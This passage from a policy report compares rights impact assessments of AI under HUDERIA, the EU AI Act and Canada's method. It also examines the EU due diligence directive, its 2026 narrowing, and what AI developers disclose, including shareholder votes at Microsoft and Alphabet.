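The deduction also doesn't depend on the type of mitigation. Good privacy controls and thorough paperwork help a department reach 80% even if the main danger is that the system discriminates against disabled applicants. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), an expert note for EU-funded researchers, uses a different method. It rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or averages across rights, according to *Commission rights method flags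 AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). Strong privacy protection therefore can't make up for discrimination.

Canada's method still has two advantages over HUDERIA. A department can't choose its own formula, and a high score has automatic consequences. Departments also have to publish the results, so outsiders can check the answers.

### When the employer is private

If a supermarket chain buys the same CV-screening software, the applicants and the bias could be the same, but Article 27 does not apply because the supermarket does not provide a public service. Canada's questionnaire does not apply either, because it covers only federal bodies. The supermarket may choose to use HUDERIA.

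| | HUDERIA | Article 27 | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Any public body or company that chooses to | The public agency, as deployer | The federal department |
| When | From the start of the project, then repeatedly | Before first use, with updates | Before the system goes into operation, with updates |
| Who takes part | Affected people, if the user decides to consult | Consultation encouraged | Consultation earns mitigation points |
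| What becomes public | Findings, where appropriate | A summary, for public authorities | The results |
| Can it stop the project? | Yes, if the user decides so after the zero questions | Not by itself, since no approval is needed | Yes, if officials refuse approval at Levels III or IV |
| Does it bind the supermarket? | No | No | No |

There is a case for stricter rules on public bodies, because states have direct duties under human rights law and a person who needs a public service often cannot go elsewhere. But an applicant whom the supermarket wrongly rejects misses out on a job, just as they would if a public employer had rejected them. If the supermarket is in the EU, it would probably have to do a data protection impact assessment, and the AI Act requires it to tell workers' representatives and applicants that it is using the system. A human rights assessment is voluntary unless the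 company is large enough to fall under the EU's due diligence directive.

The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, examined both public and private buyers in a 2025 report on AI procurement and deployment. It found that states were moving from voluntary guidelines to binding law, but that the rules were fragmented and had broad exemptions. It called on both kinds of buyer to carry out due diligence. By that standard, the supermarket should assess the software much as the employment agency does, because the Guiding Principles apply to every company.

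### What the AI Act requires of developers

Because the supermarket does no Article 27 assessment, its applicants depend heavily on the software's developer. The developer of a high-risk system must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, check its data for bias, design the system so people can oversee it, and tell buyers about known risks. These duties apply whether the buyer is public or private, and for recruitment software they also start on 2 December 2027. European standards bodies are working out the details. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft risk management standard covers fundamental rights and the needs of vulnerable people.

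The supermarket's applicants may wait much longer for this protection. If the developer first sells the software before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, it can keep selling that version to private customers without meeting the high-risk rules. The 2030 deadline covers only systems intended for public authorities. Frequent software updates will end this exemption for many products, but it gives companies some reason to keep selling an old design.

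The supermarket could also have a general-purpose chatbot rank the CVs instead of using specialised software. By giving the chatbot a high-risk purpose, the supermarket may legally become the provider and take on the developer's duties. The original developer would normally have to share documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that customers are not to turn its system into a high-risk one. The supermarket could then be responsible for a model it cannot examine.

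Some developer duties already apply. Since 2 December 2026, the EU AI Act has banned the sale of AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that can foreseeably and reproducibly produce such material and lack reasonable and adequate safeguards. Developers therefore have to consider misuse as well as intended use, which the OECD's guidance also recommends.

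Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the Act defines broadly enough to include large-scale harm to fundamental rights. They can use a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that one of the code's commitments requires a developer to allocate responsibility within the company for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The developer must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power. This resembles the first step of due diligence, but it covers only systemic risks.

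The code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination is not one of the four, so a developer could follow the code without ever testing how its model ranks job applicants.

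## EU law, investor pressure and what companies have published

The AI Act lets most private users of AI, such as the supermarket, skip a human rights assessment. The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) applies to every industry, but only to very large companies. It takes effect in July 2029. Until then, what outsiders learn about an AI developer's human rights work depends largely on what the developer chooses to publish and how hard its investors press.

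### What the directive requires

*Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) turns much of the UN and OECD process into legal duties, including running a complaints procedure, publishing a yearly statement and remedying harm the company caused or contributed to.

Companies look for harm in two stages. They first use information they can reasonably get, normally without questioning their business partners, to find the areas where harm is most likely and most severe. They then study those areas in depth. An AI developer might identify data labelling in the first stage, then examine its contractors' pay, hours and exposure to disturbing images in the second. At least every five years, companies must check whether their measures work, and they must do so sooner after a significant change or if new risks arise. Five years is a long time in AI, so how often developers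 must check depends largely on whether regulators treat a new model as a significant change.

Fines depend on how a company behaved, so one that takes appropriate measures and still misses a harm does not face a penalty for it. This is close to the older legal meaning of due diligence, which Ruggie and Sherman rejected as a reading of the UN Guiding Principles.

### How the 2026 amendment narrowed it

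The EU cut the directive back before it had applied to anyone. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) made these changes, among others:

| | 2024 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Foreign companies | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
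| Start date | 2027 to 2029, depending on size | 26 July 2029 for all |
| Civil liability | EU-wide rules | National law |
| Last resort with a harmful business partner | Suspend or end the relationship | Suspend the relationship |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |

The EU's stated aims were to reduce the burden on business and to concentrate on the companies with the most influence over others. The environmental law charity ClientEarth reports that the European Ombudsman found maladministration in how the Commission prepared the proposal, which went ahead without a proper impact assessment.

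The change to liability matters most to people who have been harmed. Under the 2024 version, a company that intentionally or negligently failed in its duties was liable for the damage this caused. Now victims have a right to full compensation only if national law makes the company liable. Governments also no longer have to let trade unions and campaign groups sue on victims' behalf, or apply their own liability rules to claims that foreign law would otherwise govern. If a data labeller in Kenya sues a French developer in France, Kenyan law could therefore apply unless France chooses otherwise.

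Regulators can still impose fines, up to a uniform maximum of 3% of worldwide turnover. For a group with sales of €400 billion, the maximum fine would be €12 billion.

The amendment also bars national parliaments from setting stricter general due diligence rules on the core duties or regulating due diligence for a whole industry. They may still make rules for specific products, services or situations, so a country could probably require due diligence on facial recognition.

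### Which AI developers it covers

A company has to meet the size tests two years in a row. For a US developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic, only sales in the EU count, not the number of employees. A US developer with worldwide revenue of €20 billion would pass the threshold if 8% came from the EU (€1.6 billion) but not if 7% did (€1.4 billion). The test uses sales from the year before last, so a fast-growing developer comes under the directive some time after its sales reach the threshold.

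Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a much easier case. Its worldwide revenue was $109.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Quartr's *Alphabet (GOOG) Proxy filing summary*. At that rate, it would pass the test if just 0.5 per cent of its sales were in the EU. Its duties would cover its AI work as well as its advertising, phones and data centres, because the directive applies to a group's operations worldwide.

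The directive covers Mistral, the French developer, only if it has more than 5,000 employees and more than €1.5 billion in turnover. The employee threshold suits AI badly, since a developer can earn a great deal with few staff. It doesn't apply to foreign companies, and the European Commission's 2024 *Directive on Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Frequently asked questions* explains that regulators would find it very hard to check their headcount. A European developer with 2,000 employees and €3 billion in revenue would therefore be exempt, while a US rival with the same number of employees and €2 billion in EU sales would be covered. The Commission expected the original thresholds to cover about 6,000 European companies and 900 foreign ones, but among AI developers the rules could cover more foreign companies than European ones.

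An exempt developer may still be affected as a supplier. If a large carmaker builds Mistral's model into its cars, Mistral becomes one of its suppliers and may have to answer questions about its practices. The carmaker may question a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere.

### Does it cover what customers do with a model?

The directive covers a company's own operations, those of its subsidiaries, and those of business partners in its "chain of activities". Under Article 3(1)(g), the supply side of that chain includes partners' work on developing, producing or providing goods and services. The sales side includes only the "distribution, transport and storage of a product", and only when a partner does this for the company or on its behalf. A customer's use of a model falls outside the chain because it is none of these activities.

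The sales half of the definition also mentions only products, while the supply half mentions both products and services. A company that resells access to a hosted model could therefore argue that it distributes a service and is outside the chain. The omission does not look like an oversight, because the human rights federation FIDH pointed out while the EU was drafting the law that the member states' version left out services on the sales side.

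The case for covering customers' use depends on the words "own operations", which the directive does not define. The European Commission says companies must identify harm from the use of their products if it is "linked to their own operations", and must change the product's design or distribution where necessary. Allison-Hope and Pielemeier (2025) build on this view in *The Most Important Piece of Tech Regulation You've Never Heard Of*. They trace the directive's narrow definition of a company's responsibility for its business partners to a compromise with European manufacturers, who did not want to track their partners' conduct and answer for it. On their reading, this definition does not limit a company's responsibility for its own design and sales. BSR's examples of what would then be covered are how a developer designs an AI system to deal with bias and the sale of surveillance software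 to buyers likely to use it for persecution.

Other advisers read the directive more narrowly. *The scope of your value chain*, a guide from the accounting firm Grant Thornton, treats end-users as excluded. The 2026 amendment did not change the definition. BSR's *EU CSDDD Finalized* acknowledges it is "not entirely clear" how far due diligence should cover misuse by customers.

| Activity | Covered? |
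|---|---|
| The developer designs and trains a model | Yes, as its own operations |
| A contractor labels the training data | Yes, as part of the supply side |
| A reseller distributes the model on the developer's behalf | Probably, if the model counts as a product |
| A customer uses the model to harm people | Disputed |

The text best supports a position between the two, in which a developer is responsible for its own decisions about design and sales but has no clear duty to supervise its customers. The directive's definition of stakeholders includes people whose rights a company's products and services could directly affect, which would be odd if harm from using those products never counted. On this reading, Company X, from the OECD's example, would be responsible for selling its monitoring software to the union-busting firm, but probably not for the university's secret use of it.

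The Commission's answers are only an interpretation, not law, and the EU's Court of Justice may disagree with them. The Commission must publish guidelines on due diligence by July 2027. In its questionnaire on the guidelines, reproduced in Accountancy Europe's *Open Public Consultation on the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive Guidelines* (2026), the Commission asks whether they should give examples of harm. An example about a customer's use of AI would be very helpful.

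*The EU AI Act and the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, from the British legal research institute BIICL, warns that companies covered by both laws may claim that complying with the AI Act is enough to satisfy the directive. That claim looks weak generally, because the directive gives way only where another EU law conflicts with it and sets more extensive or more specific duties. A developer whose hiring software meets every rule in the AI Act would still have to look into the conditions of its data labellers.

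### What companies publish without being made to

Some companies already commission human rights assessments of their AI. In 2019 BSR assessed a Google tool that recognises celebrities' faces, and Google published a summary. An outside assessor hired this way may do honest work, and may have access to plans and staff that a critic would never get. But the company chooses the product, pays the assessor and decides what to release, so it can pick a product where the findings are unlikely to damage it.

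Shareholders have made this complaint about Google. *AI impact on Human Rights Assessment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, from the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), sets out their proposal for Alphabet's 2024 annual meeting. They observed that Google had published an assessment of the celebrity tool, while its targeted advertising affects billions of people and advertising brought in about 80% of Alphabet's revenue in 2022. Under the UN's severity test, the number of people affected would be a reason to look at advertising first.

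The World Benchmarking Alliance, a non-profit organisation that ranks companies on their social impact, examines what 200 large technology companies disclose. In early 2026 it reported that 77 of them, or 38%, had published AI principles. None had shown that it carried out comprehensive human rights impact assessments of its AI, according to the Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. Companies that claimed to do proper assessments rarely disclosed which people and AI functions they covered, or what they found. Only Microsoft came close, with an assessment it commissioned of the technology it licenses to law enforcement agencies.

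That finding is hard to reconcile with the World Benchmarking Alliance's own earlier count of 16 companies conducting such assessments, published in *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024).

| Companies out of 200 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| Included human rights in them | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| Had or explained internal AI governance | 19 | 41 | 24 |
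| Conducted human rights impact assessments of AI | 6 | 16 | 0 |

The fall from 16 companies to zero within about a year probably reflects stricter criteria, not companies abandoning assessments. The World Benchmarking Alliance calls its criteria "strengthened", and the later count required evidence of comprehensive assessments, whereas many companies had disclosed only narrow ones. The other figures fit this explanation. The two counts of published principles, which are simple to check, kept rising, while the governance count fell along with the assessment count. The zero therefore means that no company met the stricter disclosure standard. Some may do thorough assessments without publishing them, which is little use to the people affected.

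The German software company SAP has not published a human rights assessment. According to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025), it does put every AI project through an ethics assessment, and it has reviewed about 1,500 cases in recent years. It prohibits some uses outright and turns down projects that fail. A process like this may prevent more harm than a published study of a single product, but outsiders have to rely on SAP's own account of how well it works.

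### Investors who ask for more

The World Benchmarking Alliance also runs a coalition that presses technology companies on AI. In November 2025 the coalition included 64 investors, who together managed $11.3 trillion. That figure covers all the assets they manage, not just their holdings in technology companies, so it overstates their influence over any one company.

Between 2022 and late 2025, 52 of the 76 companies the investors approached responded in some way, and 31 agreed to meet. Of the world's five biggest technology companies, only Microsoft actively engaged, while Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Meta had poor records of engagement.

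In the coalition's first phase, 19 of the 44 companies it approached published AI principles for the first time. Some told investors privately that the pressure had prompted or hastened the decision. The coalition probably had some effect, though only on the disclosure that requires the least effort from a company. During the same period, ChatGPT made AI a public concern and the EU was writing the AI Act, and the coalition did not compare the companies it approached with similar ones it had not.

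### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Despite its record on engagement and disclosure, Microsoft faced a serious human rights controversy in August 2025, when the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was using its technology for surveillance of Palestinian civilians. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Microsoft found evidence that supported the report and in September cut off a military intelligence unit's access to some services on Azure, its cloud platform.

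Microsoft used its leverage as the service's host only after journalists had described the surveillance, so its own checks had failed either to detect the use or to stop it. Such use is hard to detect because a cloud company has good reasons not to read its customers' files, so it is more important to ask before the sale what a military intelligence unit is likely to do with the service. The dispute over the CSDDD matters in this case because the surveillance was a customer's use of a product.

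At Microsoft's annual meeting on 5 December 2025, shareholders rejected two human rights proposals that the board opposed. One was for the company to assess how well its due diligence prevents customers from using its AI and cloud products to violate human rights or the laws of war. It had 58 co-filers and won more than 26% of the vote. The other, for a report on data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records, won more than 27%.

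Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, supported the due diligence proposal, though first-time proposals rarely get its support. Its competitor Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. JLens, an investment adviser affiliated with the Anti-Defamation League, campaigned against the proposal, saying it was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel. Some votes on each side may therefore reflect views about the war more than about due diligence.

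### The votes at Alphabet

Alphabet's shareholders voted twice on a proposal for the company to publish an independent human rights impact assessment of its AI-driven advertising. The proposal won 18.56% of the vote in June 2024. It won 14.29% in June 2025, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Impact of AI Driven Advertising Practices at Alphabet*. Glass Lewis supported it in 2025.

Alphabet's voting system distorts these percentages, which are much lower than Microsoft's. Its Class B shares, most of which belong to the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin, carry ten votes each. In 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote won 31% support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates that it would have won about 96% without the Class B shares.

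Together those two figures imply that Class B shares cast roughly 68% of the votes (1 − 31/96). If they cast the same proportion in the earlier years, and all of it against the advertising assessment, the other shareholders voted like this:

| Meeting | Official support | Estimated support without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | 18.56% | 57% |
| June 2025 | 14.29% | 44% |

These rough estimates suggest that the proposal was more popular with Alphabet's ordinary shareholders than the due diligence proposal was with Microsoft's, and that it may have had a majority in 2024. They also suggest that support fell the next year, which the founders' votes cannot explain because they counted against the proposal in both years.

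Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025) reported that Alphabet urged shareholders to reject the 2025 proposal. The sponsors of the two proposals quote the company's position that it already builds human rights into its processes, with executive oversight, and that it uses human rights due diligence in assessing new AI projects. They replied that Alphabet had announced more than 30 new advertising features and products in a single quarter without making clear what due diligence it had done on them. To pre-empt objections about cost and secrecy, they had asked for an assessment at reasonable cost that left out confidential information.

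Companies gave the investor coalition other reasons for doing little. Some, including makers of AI chips, said the AI systems people eventually use were not a core part of their business. Others, mostly outside the core technology industry, said the risks mattered less to them and standards were still at an early stage. The point about standards is reasonable, and in 2024 the World Benchmarking Alliance itself called the lack of clear guidelines for assessing AI a major obstacle. The chipmakers' argument is weaker, because the UN Guiding Principles also apply to harm that is directly linked to a company's products through its customers. Alphabet's claim to have good internal processes may well be true, but shareholders cannot check it without the kind of assessment they asked for.
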